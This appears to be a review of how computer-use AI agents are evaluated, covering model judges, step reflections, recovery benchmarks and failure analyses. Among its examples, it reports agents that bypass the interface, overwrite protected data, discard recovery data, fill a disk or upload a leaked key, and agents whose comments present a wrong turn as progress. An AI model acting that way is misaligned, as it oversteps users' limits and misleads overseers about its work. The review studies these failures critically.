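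Small differences in these rates mean much less, because the rates come from the judge's progress labels, which are among its least reliable. Checking work also lowers an agent's rate. Opus 5 made progress on 86.5% of its steps and GPT-5.6-Sol on 78.9%, but Sol's rate could be lower simply because it checks its work more often.

A step that made no progress did not necessarily cause the run to fail. An agent may click the wrong menu, close it and continue without harm, while the step that ruined the task may have looked productive at the time. To establish that a step caused the failure, researchers would have to return to it, change the action and rerun the rest of the task, probably many times. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) examined this problem for agents that write software and concluded that measuring the effect of single steps requires too many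 reruns to be practical. The paper also warns against treating signals that predict what an agent will do next as evidence of which step caused the outcome.

### One route, written in advance

An ordered list of subgoals can penalise an agent for doing the work in another good order. One OSWorld-Pro task asks for a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet, a written report and a presentation, and the subgoals follow that order. But the agent could write most of the report before opening the spreadsheet, since only one table in the report needs the figures. It could also make the title slide and agenda at any time.

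The labelling rules don't allow for this, because a step that targets neither the current subgoal nor the next one counts as unrelated to the task. An agent that starts with the presentation would get no credit for those steps, even if all three documents turned out perfectly. The task also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' requirement that each subgoal depend on the one before it.

The ordering rule also makes some recoveries hard to record. If an agent notices while making the presentation that a total in the spreadsheet is wrong, it should go back and fix the total. But the judge's instructions don't allow it to assign those steps to the earlier spreadsheet subgoal. So although labels on live runs can in principle show recovery, OSWorld-Pro is much better suited to showing it within a subgoal than across several.

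Subgoal labels can overstate an agent's success when it undoes its own work. A subgoal counts as complete if any step completed it, so an agent that adds the right chart and later deletes it can still get credit. A check of the final files would show that the chart is missing, and that result matters more to a user who wants the finished documents.

The evaluation also depends on the quality of the subgoals. If the model that writes them leaves out a requirement, an agent can complete every subgoal without completing the task. People corrected the lists for this reason, but some subgoals remain open to interpretation. In the business review, for example, the last subgoal is to apply "consistent visual styling and branding" to every slide.

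Annotators took 5 to 20 hours to label each task and over 5,000 hours to label the whole benchmark. Even at five hours, an average recording takes more than five minutes per step. At that rate, one of Claude Opus 4.7's 318-step runs on *OSWORLD 2.0* would take about 29 hours to label, and a full set of 108 tasks would take about 3,100 hours. The best model judge labelled the whole OSWorld-Pro set for about $250, so new agents get model labels despite the judge's weaknesses.

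### Scoring each turn with a model

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, rely on a model for step scores from the start. Their 320 tasks use simulated services, such as email and calendars, which agents operate through tool calls instead of a desktop screen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores every turn from 0 to 1 on whether it serves the goal (*g*), whether it is efficient (*e*), how well it uses the available information (*i*) and whether the agent checks its results (*v*). The score for a turn is

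g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score for a run is the average over its turns. Because *g* multiplies everything else, a turn that has nothing to do with the goal scores zero however efficient it is.

In one run, the agent had to find the dimensions of a bag for carrying fish in a university experiment and calculate its volume. It got the right answer in six turns, but it opened an irrelevant page on the third, which a check of the final answer alone would have missed. That turn scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066, and the whole run scored 0.662. Without the detour, the run would have scored about 0.78.

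According to *ClawTrack*, the main weakness of every agent it tested was checking results. This is plausible, but the scoring may exaggerate the weakness. In the example, all five turns before the last score 0.50 for checking, which the paper describes as the default for turns that don't end the run. On a long run, an agent's average checking score will therefore tend to be near 0.5, even if the agent checks everything carefully at the end.

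The process scores do seem useful for choosing training data. Wu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 successful runs with high process scores, and copies of the same models on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random. The smallest model passed 44 of the 229 test tasks at least once in three attempts after training on the selected runs, and 34 after training on the random ones. A run passes only if the same judge also gives it a high enough process score, so some of this gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. But the average task score, which measures the result separately, also rose from 0.326 to 0.410.

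There is less evidence that the judge scores turns as people would. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks, and their agreement with the judge (κ = 0.851) was high and close to their agreement with one another (0.874). However, a sample of 50 can miss a rare kind of error. If the judge badly misread 5% of turns, the sample would have about an 8% chance of including none of them. A sample of 50 steps from OSWorld-Pro would contain only about eight that people marked infeasible, too few to measure how often OSWorld-Pro's judge misses such steps.

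## Machine-written reflections on each step as evidence of competence

Models also write *step reflections*, which are comments on what an agent's last action did and whether it was right. Either the agent or another model can write them. Reflections cost far less than human step labels, are easy to read, and look like a careful worker's notes. But developers mostly use them to train models, and reflections that are good for training can still be poor evidence of how well an agent works.

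### From a recording to a reflection

AgentNet, the collection that supplied AgentNetBench's 100 test tasks, shows how developers make reflections. For *OpenCUA*, Wang and colleagues had over 600 people record tasks on their own computers, using a background program that captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. They kept 22,625 recordings, which averaged 18.6 steps each.

One task can produce thousands of raw signals, so software merges them into steps, such as combining a string of key presses into typed text. The software then pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, it uses a screenshot from before the pointer began to move, because a pointer already resting on the right button would reveal where to click.

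Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes most of the text in the record, in three roles. As the *reflector*, it compares the screenshots from before and after an action, reads the action's code, and decides whether the step was correct and whether it was redundant. If the step was correct, it describes what changed on the screen; otherwise, it explains what was wrong. As the *generator*, it writes the reasoning that leads up to the action. Its input already includes the action and a red marker showing where the person clicked. As the *summarizer*, it makes vague instructions more precise and scores the whole recording.

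| Part of the record | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Clicks, typing and other actions | A person, with software merging the signals |
| Screenshots | Software, from the screen recording |
| Task instruction | A person, with Claude rewriting vague ones |
| Rating of the whole task, from "rejected" to "excellent" | A human reviewer |
| Verdict on each step, with an explanation | Claude |
| Reasoning before each action | Claude |
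| Scores for alignment with the goal, efficiency and difficulty | Claude |

The human reviewers rated tasks for clarity, diversity and complexity, so even an "excellent" rating doesn't mean every click was right. Claude judged the individual steps. The reflector checks the generator's text as well as the person's action, so a step may fail because the person clicked the wrong thing or because the generator misdescribed a good click.

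Earlier projects asked people for flawless demonstrations, which contain no examples of noticing an error. Wang and colleagues let people make mistakes. They exclude wrong or redundant steps from training so the model doesn't learn to repeat them, but the reasoning for the next step can mention the mistake and correct it.

In one recording, the task is to look up on Wikipedia the first word of a document's second paragraph and add the description as a footnote. By the fifth step, the person has copied the word "Travelers" and switched to a Google tab. The person then clicks on the search box. Claude wrote the reasoning for that step in the first person, listing four finished parts of the task and noting that the search box contains "gpt" instead of "Travelers". The model in training learns to produce both the reasoning and the click, although it produced neither in the recording.

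### What training on reflections improves

Training on written reasoning clearly helped OpenCUA's agents, but it is harder to tell how much reflection contributed. A model trained only on screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. In a narrower comparison using 17,000 recordings, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B completed 11.5% of tasks when trained with short reasoning and 15.3% when trained with longer, reflective reasoning.

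They suggest that the model became better at correcting itself, but the longer reasoning also includes more planning, a memory of earlier steps and a prediction of the action's effect, any of which could have helped. The gap is about 14 tasks. For comparison, three runs of their finished 7B model with the same 15-step limit ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, isolated the effect of reflection better. They divided both AgentNet's data and agents' own runs into steps with reflection on an error and steps without it, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four mixtures of 100,000 steps each. The middle columns of the table come from their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, in which an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong.

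| Training steps | Noticed the error | Completed the task after an error | Completed OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet without reflective steps | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| AgentNet with 10% of its own reflective steps | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| AgentNet with 10% reflective steps about agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' runs only, 10% reflective | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

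AgentNet's reflections added 0.8 points on OSWorld, or about three tasks, which could easily be chance. The same number of reflections on agents' errors added 3.5 points. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to people and agents making different mistakes. The errors in human recordings are mostly small slips that show up at once, while an agent's failure often begins with a bad plan or a misread screen and becomes visible several steps later. This explanation is plausible, but Bu and colleagues made the data on agents' errors themselves, so a replication by another group would be useful.

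Too much reflection can hurt performance. The best mixture had 10% reflective steps. At 30%, the model completed 14.8% of OSWorld tasks, fewer than with no reflective steps. The finished agent also sometimes reflected too much and wasted its budget.

### Filtering out bad steps

Developers can also use a model's verdicts to choose which steps an agent learns from. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) did this for web tasks. OpenAI's computer-use model attempted 1,326 tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the roughly 21,000 runs successful. o4-mini then graded each step from 0 to 10, partly by considering three alternative actions.

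The trained model learned only from steps with a grade above 5, by minimising

loss = −Σ mₙ log π(tₙ, aₙ | task, earlier steps, latest screenshot)

Here tₙ and aₙ are the thought and action at step *n*, π is the probability that the model gives them, and mₙ is 1 if the grade is above 5 and 0 otherwise. A bad step adds nothing to the sum, so the model doesn't learn to copy it. But the step stays in the history of later steps, so the model can learn how to continue after a mistake.

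An agent trained on all 97,000 steps from the chosen runs had an average success rate of 29.9% across ten websites, while one trained on only the 46,000 steps that passed the filter averaged 39.6%. GPT-4o both chose the training runs and judged the trained agents, so the absolute rates call for some caution. The comparison between the two agents is more reliable because GPT-4o judged both the same way.

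The filter works even though the grader is often wrong. He et al. labelled 100 random steps by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 73 of them (κ ≈ 0.46). The grader passed 47 steps, and the human labellers accepted 36 of those. They accepted 52 of the 100 steps overall, so filtering raised the share of good steps from 52% to 77%. It also discarded 16 good steps, which matters little when there are plenty more. Such a filter can help a developer a lot, but an evaluator who used it to score an agent would misjudge many steps.

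The grader is consistent, though it could be repeating the same mistakes. When He and colleagues had it grade 230 steps five times each, the median standard deviation was about half a point on the ten-point scale.

The hand labels also suggest that such grades are useful for choosing which steps people should review. People rejected 37 of the 53 steps that the grader had failed (70%) but only 11 of the 47 that it had passed (23%), so a reviewer will find mistakes about three times as often among the failed steps. Reviewing only those steps would miss 11 of the 48 bad ones, so it makes sense to check some of the passed steps too.

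### Finding where a run went wrong

Bu and colleagues used a reflector that compares a failed run with other attempts at the same task, proposes steps where the run may have gone wrong, and writes advice for each. The harness then restores the computer to its state at one of those steps, and an agent tries again with the advice. Adding these retries to the training data raised the trained agent's rate of noticing errors from 19.9% to 28.3%, and its completion rate after an error from 12.1% to 18.1%. Its OSWorld score rose only from 18.1% to 19.5%.

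If the reflector picks the wrong step in this use, the developer loses only one attempt, because a separate judge decides whether the new run succeeded. An evaluator who accepts the reflector's diagnosis without rerunning the task does not have that check.

Small error rates add up on long runs. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per run on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so a reflector that labels 97% of steps correctly would mislabel nine or ten steps in a run of that length. If the agent makes its first real mistake at step 100 and the reflector's errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm before that step is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. In the other 95% of such runs, the first step the reflector flags is a correct one.

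An accuracy of 97% is also optimistic. Bu and colleagues found that their own step critic agreed with people on 90.6% of about 200 steps. At that rate, the critic would mislabel about 30 steps in a 318-step run.

### Approving comments on a wrong turn

Reflective wording is weak evidence that an agent has checked its work, because its instructions may require that wording. The prompt in OpenCUA's training records includes an instruction to assess progress at every step, including possible errors and how to recover if the last action was wrong. A model trained on these records will write such assessments whether or not it has examined the screen carefully.

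Wang and colleagues print the full reasoning from one OSWorld run, in which their agent has to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. After three clicks, the agent reaches Chrome's extensions page, which has the switch it needs, and describes the page as "exactly where I need to be". It then leaves for the Chrome Web Store, which is for downloading published extensions. There it calls its position "a good start" and notes that the page isn't meant for local files, but still clicks Sign In.

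At Google's login page, the agent decides that it may not need an account and goes back. Six actions after its wrong turn, it is back on the extensions page, which it describes in almost the same words as before. This time it notices the switch and finishes the task.

Both descriptions of the page are accurate, but the agent followed the first with a wrong action and the second with a right one. Wang and colleagues present the run as an example of error correction, which is fair, since the agent did turn back. But the agent's later summary lists the trip to the Web Store among its successes, and the agent never describes leaving the extensions page as a mistake. Someone who judged the run by the agent's comments would see steady progress.

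A checker would correctly pass this run. In other cases, a mistaken comment hides a real fault. Wang and colleagues report that their agent may insert text one character from the right place and still judge the action correct.

### What correct steps leave out

A "correct" label in AgentNet describes an action by a person, so a high share of correct steps would mean that the people worked accurately, at least in Claude's judgement. It wouldn't measure the agent that later trains on the recordings. (The training data for the largest OpenCUA model also includes 8,000 runs by an agent that uses OpenAI's o3. Labels on those runs describe that agent, not OpenCUA.)

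Even whether the people recorded succeeded at their tasks is uncertain, because the summarizer can rewrite the instruction after the recording. This is sensible for training, which needs instructions that match the actions. But if someone did something slightly different from what they intended, the new instruction may describe what they did, and the recording will then look like a success.

Labels on an agent's own steps wouldn't settle whether it finished the task either. If an agent opens Dana's spreadsheet, sorts it correctly and stops without emailing it, Dana doesn't have the file, but there is no wrong step to label. Bu and colleagues found omissions like this in real runs. In one, an agent that had to export a slide as "res.png" opened the export window and chose the right format, but clicked Save without entering the name.

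In another case, the agent had to save a report on processor use to the desktop. It typed a valid command with the right file name, but the terminal was in the user's home folder, so the file was saved there. A reflector that compares the screens before and after the step would see a command that ran without an error message.

Success doesn't require every step to be correct either. In the *WebSTAR* runs that GPT-4o judged successful, fewer than half the steps scored above 5. The grader was strict about exploratory steps, but people also rejected 48 of the 100 steps they labelled.

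Filtered data can't show how an agent normally behaves. The agent seldom makes a mistake in the 46,000 steps that He and colleagues kept, because they first removed the failed runs and then more than half the steps from the rest. The amount of self-correction in a dataset can be equally misleading. Bu and colleagues, for example, set the share of reflective steps in their final training set at 10%.

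### Hindsight and self-assessment

AgentNet's reflector receives the result of an action before commenting on it, and the generator receives the action the person chose before writing the reasons for it. An agent doing a task has to choose each action without this information, and choosing which menu to open is much harder than recognising that the right one has opened.

He and colleagues also had a model write reasons for actions that an agent had already taken, and tested whether training on these reasons helped. It lowered their 7B model's success rate on a single attempt from 44.8% to 43.3% on WebVoyager, and by about six points on each of two other web benchmarks. But the chance of at least one success in four attempts rose on all three, from 57.2% to 64.2% on WebVoyager.

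If an agent does worse on a single attempt but better on the best of four, its results vary more from run to run. Most users would call that less reliable, although it has been interpreted as greater reliability.

Bu and colleagues tested two critics. One saw only the screen before an action and judged whether the action was a reasonable plan. The other also saw the screen after the action and judged whether it had the expected effect. The first critic's judgments matched people's on 88.7% of steps, and the second's on 90.6%. Because the critics judged different things, the small difference between these rates doesn't show that hindsight adds little.

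A model is also unreliable at checking its own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote AgentNet's reasoning and then, as the reflector, checked it. If it misread a screen while writing, it may well misread the same screen while checking. This problem is worse because model judges tend to approve what they review and to share one another's mistakes, so someone still has to compare the verdicts with independent evidence.

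### Reading the change between two screens

To comment usefully on a step, a model has to understand what changed on the screen. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, tested this with 2,013 examples from recordings of office work on Ubuntu. They describe the state of a computer as

s = (v, h, p, r, c)

where *v* is what the interface shows, *h* is hidden application state such as the clipboard, *p* is the stored files, *r* is the running processes and *c* is the context of the task. A screenshot is o = R(s), a picture that leaves out much of that state.

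In 1,550 of the examples, a model is shown the screen just before and just after an action and has to name the action. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best overall, with a macro-F1 of 0.80. It did very well on clicks (an F1 of 0.96) but less well on drags (0.75) and keyboard commands (0.66). It identified the exact keys for only 46.4% of the keyboard commands. The keyboard results are worrying because people often save, copy and undo with the keyboard.

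AgentNet's reflector has an easier job than the benchmark task in that it is given the action and only has to judge the effect. But the benchmark is itself easier than ordinary work, because Pillai and colleagues kept only pairs of screenshots that were enough to identify one action. Their review removed 43% of the candidates, so for many ordinary steps even a careful person may not be able to tell what happened from two screenshots.

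The remaining 463 examples test whether a model can put three shuffled screenshots in order. The best score was 65.1% when all three came from the same recording. In 105 examples, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model was not warned. Claude Opus 4.8 found the stray screenshot 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. When it found the stray screenshot, it therefore put the other two in the right order only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

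These screenshots can be minutes apart, with many actions in between, so the test is harder than comparing consecutive screens. It is closer to what an agent faces late in a long run, when it has to tell an old version of a document from the current one. An agent that confuses the two may report progress it has already lost.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

GUI-RobustEval uses 1,216 test cases to measure whether agents can recover from mistakes that agents really make. To build it, Bu and colleagues collected failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents, and experts identified the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated errors before it. The harness replays each run up to the mistake, continues for zero, one, three or five more steps, and then hands control to a new agent along with the history. A model judges whether the new agent noticed the error from its first thought after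 the takeover. The model's judgments matched human judgments on at least 96% of a sample of 200.

The last two columns show how often each agent completed the task after taking over at a depth of zero or five steps. (The paper describes depth zero inconsistently, once as the moment right after the mistake and once as a run with no mistake yet.)

| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed, depth 0 | Completed, depth 5 |
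|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 19.0% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The OpenCUA agents, which were trained on AgentNet's reflections, detected about half of the errors, so an evaluator who relied on their first comments would miss the other half. That rate is roughly in line with the recovery test by Hu and colleagues, in which no agent detected more than 44.0% of the errors it inherited. Newer agents may well do better.

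An agent can also notice an error without being able to fix it. GPT-5.1 noticed about a third of the errors whether it ran alone or with Jedi-7B, a smaller model that works out where to click, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B. The extra successes came from carrying out the repair, which the comments don't measure.

The results from Bu and colleagues don't quite support their claim that an agent must be aware of an error to recover from it. GUI-Owl-7B mentioned the error in only 5.9% of cases but completed 10.4% of tasks even at depth five. It may have noticed some errors later, or avoided their effects without writing about them. Judging an agent by its first comment can therefore underrate it as well as overrate it.

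Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. On average, agents recovered from 45.4% of typing errors and 43.1% of clicks on the wrong button, but from only 12.7% of errors where they worked on the wrong file, cells or slide. The screen may look fine after this last kind of error because the action itself was correct.

### Testing whether reflections are accurate

An evaluator who wants to use reflections as evidence can start by having people label a sample of steps as right or wrong. The labellers shouldn't see the reflections, since a fluent explanation could sway them. The sample also needs plenty of wrong steps. If it has only ten and a reflector catches seven, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

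The evaluator can then compare the reflections with checks of the final state. Suppose an agent completes 20.6% of its tasks overall. If the runs whose reflections report no unresolved problem pass the checker 22% of the time, the reflections add almost no information. If those runs pass 80% of the time, the reflections are useful, at least for that agent. The comparison works best across several runs of the same task. Otherwise, easy tasks could explain the whole difference, because they produce both clean reflections and good results.

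When evaluators plant errors in a run, they know in advance where the mistakes are. GUI-RobustEval provides a way to plant them, but a fair test of reflections also needs runs without errors, because otherwise an agent that reported a mistake every time would get a perfect score for noticing. Some of the planted errors should not be visible on the screen, such as a file in the wrong folder, to test whether the agent opens the folder to check.

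Finally, the evaluator can remove the reflections and see whether the agent gets worse. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that can write either a thought and an action or the action alone. It completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks with thoughts and 16.9% without, a difference of about six tasks. In a separate experiment, keeping the thoughts from earlier steps in the history brought no benefit. Their thoughts contain plans as well as reflections, so a more precise test would remove only the comment on the last action, or replace an approving comment with a critical one. If the agent's next action doesn't change, the comment probably had little influence on it.

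## What whole recordings and users' choices show about how agents work

A recording of a whole run lets a reviewer trace a mistake from its start to the harm it caused. In one run from *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code. At step 36 it displayed a file of credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. At step 56 it read a program with a secret key written into it, and by step 391 it had uploaded that program. A check of the uploaded files finds the leaked key, but only the recording shows that the agent had seen it more than 300 steps earlier.

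The difficulty with recordings is deciding which of several hundred events made the run fail.

### Handled, blocked or untested

The XLANG Lab reviewed runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labelled each difficulty in each task separately, to distinguish failures that a difficulty caused from those that merely occurred on the same task. A difficulty is *handled* if the agent reached it and dealt with it, *blocked* if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and *untested* if the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

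These labels can differ from the score in both directions. In the DS-2019 visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed the missing money and asked the user about it, so the lab marked that difficulty as handled even though the checker took off points for something else. GPT-5.5 got a passing score in a browser game by having a script play it, but the lab marked the fast-changing screen as untested because the agent never had to react to it.

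The second kind of case can change what a score means. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with screens that keep moving, more than any other model in the comparison. But two of the three are probably the game and a hotel booking in which it bypassed the page's controls. If so, at most one of the three is evidence that it can act on a moving screen.

The lab concludes that agents are weakest on hidden state, meaning facts missing from the instruction that the agent has to find, track and update. It says agents score lowest on the four difficulties of this kind, but its own scores don't show that. The table gives the partial score first and binary completion second.

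| Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 108 | 49.1% / 13.9% | 49.5% / 13.0% |
| Implicit-state inference | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Conflict disambiguation | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| Tutorial following | 43.2% / 9.1% | 37.5% / 9.1% |

Both agents score about as well on the four hidden-state difficulties as they do overall, and worse on following a tutorial. They may still be weak at handling hidden state, since many things affect a score, but the evidence for that has to come from the labels and from particular runs. The labels also depend on judgement, and the lab doesn't report how often two reviewers would choose the same label.

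A better test of a proposed cause is whether it produces the same failure again. *ProbeAgent* (2026) breaks each explanation into the wrong or missing action, the point where it occurs, the condition that triggers it and the action that would correct it. It then sets new tasks that keep the trigger but change the rest of the task. Suppose an agent sorts Dana's orders but never sends them. New tasks might ask it to resize and upload a photo, or to total some invoices and post the result in a chat. If it keeps skipping the upload or the post, the explanation gains support. If it completes that step every time, the first failure was probably a one-off mistake.

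### A changed budget and a moving pop-up

In the purchase-order task, notifications of the manager's rule changes appear in the corner of the screen while the agent is reading staff requests. In one, the manager reverses a decision about a camera for the marketing team, and in another, the manager doubles the hardware limit to $2,000. The agent then has to recheck rows it has already decided.

Three agents failed this task in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. MiniMax M3 picked up some of the corrections but missed the same approval as Opus 4.7, altered the protected row and included rejected requests in its log.

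The lab marked MiniMax M3 as blocked by the changing rules. That seems right but incomplete. Altering a protected row would have been a mistake even if the manager had never changed her mind, so an agent that monitored the chat perfectly could still have failed. The row GPT-5.5 overwrote also has no obvious connection to the new messages.

The moving pop-up is an advertisement that covers part of the search results in a hotel-booking task. In three successive screenshots it appears at the upper right, lower left and middle right, and the agent keeps clicking where the Close button used to be.

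According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, no amount of extra reasoning can make up for the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click on a moving pop-up advertisement. Extra reasoning could even hurt by giving the advertisement more time to move. But the lab marked the pop-up as handled in Opus 4.7's run, because the agent got past it and reached the checkout. The task is therefore possible, though very awkward, for an agent that works from still images. A model that responds faster might do better without being any better at reading the page.

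### Where the effort goes

The lab also divided the recordings into windows of five steps and classified what the agents were doing in each. Finding things on the screen took up 15.5% of the effort, working out how tools behave 13.8%, extracting information 12.8%, carrying out actions 10.1%, and verification 9.8%. Recovery and repair together stayed below 7% for every model. Opus 4.7, for example, spent less than 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair.

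The effort shares are weak evidence for the lab's plausible expectation that more monitoring and self-repair would bring large gains. An agent will spend little time on repairs if it makes few mistakes, but also if it makes many and notices none. Recovery tests directly measure something more informative, the share of mistakes that an agent notices and fixes.

The shares also depend on the counting method. In a separate set of labels for the same benchmark, 56.5% of GPT-5.5's runs and 90.7% of Opus 4.7's contain repeated, unproductive attempts at recovery. Such attempts are evidently common, even if they take up little of the total effort.

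Time spent on verification doesn't show whether the agent checked the right thing, either. In the task with the spiders, the agent confirmed that the edited video had the right length and number of frames, but neither check could reveal that one of its black boxes was on the wrong side of the picture.

The agents also had different working styles. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 devoted roughly 37% to these and roughly 37% to the visible interface. MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its effort on unproductive retries and changes of approach, and it also had the most runs that scored zero.

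The lab cautions that it had only one run per model on each task and that strategy is confounded with ability, yet it calls wavering between styles a failure mode in itself. Failure could easily cause the wavering instead, since an agent that can't get either style to work may keep switching. GPT-5.5 also had each run's outcome and scoring feedback when it labelled the agents' behaviour, which may have made failed runs look more aimless, although people checked the labels. A fairer test would have the same model attempt the same tasks several times, sometimes with instructions to stick to one style.

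### One cause for each failure

After excluding the wrong and unclear verdicts in their audit, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. They assigned each a single cause, the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later one was easier to see.

| Stage | Cause | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (35.2%) | Going against the instruction | 18 |
| | Replanning without finding an alternative | 20 |
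| | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Using a tool incorrectly | 6 |
| | Losing earlier information | 2 |
| Verification and feedback (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 |
| | Stopping too early | 8 |
| | Checking badly or not at all | 4 |
| Other or ambiguous (11.5%) | | 14 |

Verification and feedback failures outnumber planning failures by only five, too few to show which is more common. The two AI models that labelled the runs also agreed only moderately on causes (κ = 0.41). They assigned different causes to at least 45% of the failures that both labelled genuine, and other human reviewers might well have settled those cases differently.

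In most of the verification and feedback failures, the agent repeated itself. In one run, it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Only 12 of the 122 failures came from stopping early or checking badly, whereas *OSWORLD 2.0* labels 75% to 83% of each model's runs as having a premature stop. The difference is partly because each of those runs could have several labels, and partly because longer tasks give an agent more to leave unfinished. Both studies find that agents verify their work poorly, but they mostly describe different behaviour.

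They differ on memory as well. Dong and colleagues found that losing earlier information caused only two of the 122 failures, while the XLANG Lab considers it one of the main problems on long tasks. The two views are compatible, because Dong and colleagues used older and mostly shorter tasks, where agents had much less to forget.

The rule for choosing a cause may also make execution errors look rarer than they are. An agent that clicks just beside a button can usually try again, so one missed click doesn't make the run fail. If the agent repeats the same click 20 times, the failure may be counted as ignoring feedback, even though better aim would have prevented it.

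Dong and colleagues propose detecting this kind of repetition with a simple program that flags repeated actions when the screen stays the same. They did not test it, and they note that slow-loading pages could set off false alarms. The program would need no AI model and would leave reviewers more time for subtler failures.

### Misclicks still matter for weaker agents

*OSWORLD 2.0* says that agents' failures are not about basic control of the interface. On OSWorld-Pro, however, the model judge's labels credited fewer than half of MiniMax M3's steps with a click as progress. The XLANG Lab's own labels also record trouble reading or using the screen in 61.1% of MiniMax M3's runs, compared with 46.3% for Opus 4.7 and 20.4% for GPT-5.5. (GPT-5.5 had fewer opportunities for such trouble, since it worked through the visible interface to any meaningful extent in only 29 of its 108 runs.)

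These findings are compatible because a misclick ruins a run only if the agent fails to recover from it. Suppose a task needs 200 clicks and an agent recovers from 95% of its misclicks. If it misses 1% of the time, its chance of getting through without lasting damage is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If it misses 20% of the time, the chance is

(1 − 0.20 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The first agent will mostly fail for reasons other than misclicks, such as missing a message or misreading a policy. The second will often fail because it misclicks, so training it to track the manager's messages would help little until it clicks more accurately.

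### When a shortcut counts

The XLANG Lab reports that agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application state in about 14%. These figures combine 108 runs by GPT-5.5 with 108 by Opus 4.7, so they don't describe agents in general.

The category behind the 33% is also broader than its name, because it includes runs in which the agent forced a program to close or changed the system's settings. Opus 4.7 changed system settings in 35 of its 45 counted runs. Excluding these two kinds of behaviour leaves at most 28 of the 216 runs (13%), in which an agent changed an application's internal data directly, used a hidden interface or reused the user's logged-in session.

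Working through code is not in itself a violation. In the expense claim, the agent wrote a short program to assemble three attachments from evidence it had already collected. The user wanted the attachments and had no reason to care how the agent made them. Likewise, an agent that draws a part in FreeCAD with a script is using a feature the program offers to everyone.

Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends mostly on what the user asked for and allowed. It is acceptable if it stays within the access the user meant to give, respects the limits of the task and produces something the user can use in the same way as a result produced without the shortcut. An agent that bypasses a confirmation screen may violate those limits even when the result is correct, because the screen may be there to let the user stop the action.

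Having a script play the browser game harmed nobody, but the score no longer measured reactions to a changing screen, which the task was meant to test. A benchmark meant only to measure whether agents finish office work can accept any permitted method, but one meant to measure skill with windows and menus has to block other methods, require evidence that only the intended method leaves behind, or label those runs as untested for that skill.

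Forbidding every shortcut would also distort the results. People use keyboard shortcuts, scripts and import functions, and an agent that had to enter 60 receipts by hand when the program could import them would be a worse assistant.

### Eight checks for side effects

For some of its tasks, the XLANG Lab checks for serious side effects that may not affect the score. Three of the eight checks look for a disk left nearly full, documents the agent damaged or deleted, and unexpected programs still running. A fourth looks for leaked passwords and keys. The other four look for weakened security: users added to powerful permission groups, changes to the rules for administrator access, a bypassed sandbox (which isolates an application from the rest of the system), and screen access left open to other programs.

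*OSWORLD 2.0* gives examples but no failure rates for these checks, so it is hard to tell how common the side effects are. In one run, an agent found that only about 398 MB of disk space was left but downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and the disk then filled up completely. A full disk could stop a user's computer from working, even if the agent mixed the soundtrack well.

The checks can miss harm that leaves no trace in the places they inspect. While adding a spinning logo to a presentation, GPT-5.5 forced all of LibreOffice to close five times because the program had become unstable. LibreOffice then offered to recover the open document. The agent declined, confirmed that it wanted to discard the recovery data, and finished with a score of 0.75. If the user had been writing an unsaved letter in another window, the agent could have destroyed it without damaging any file the checker inspected.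 The recording is better evidence here because it includes the warning that the agent dismissed.

### Letting users choose between agents

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users set their own tasks and choose the agent they prefer, whereas reviewers of recordings usually decide in advance what to look for. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, opens websites or uploads files, and writes an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempt the task at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches the two replays side by side, chooses a winner or a tie, and marks each agent as correct, partially correct or wrong.

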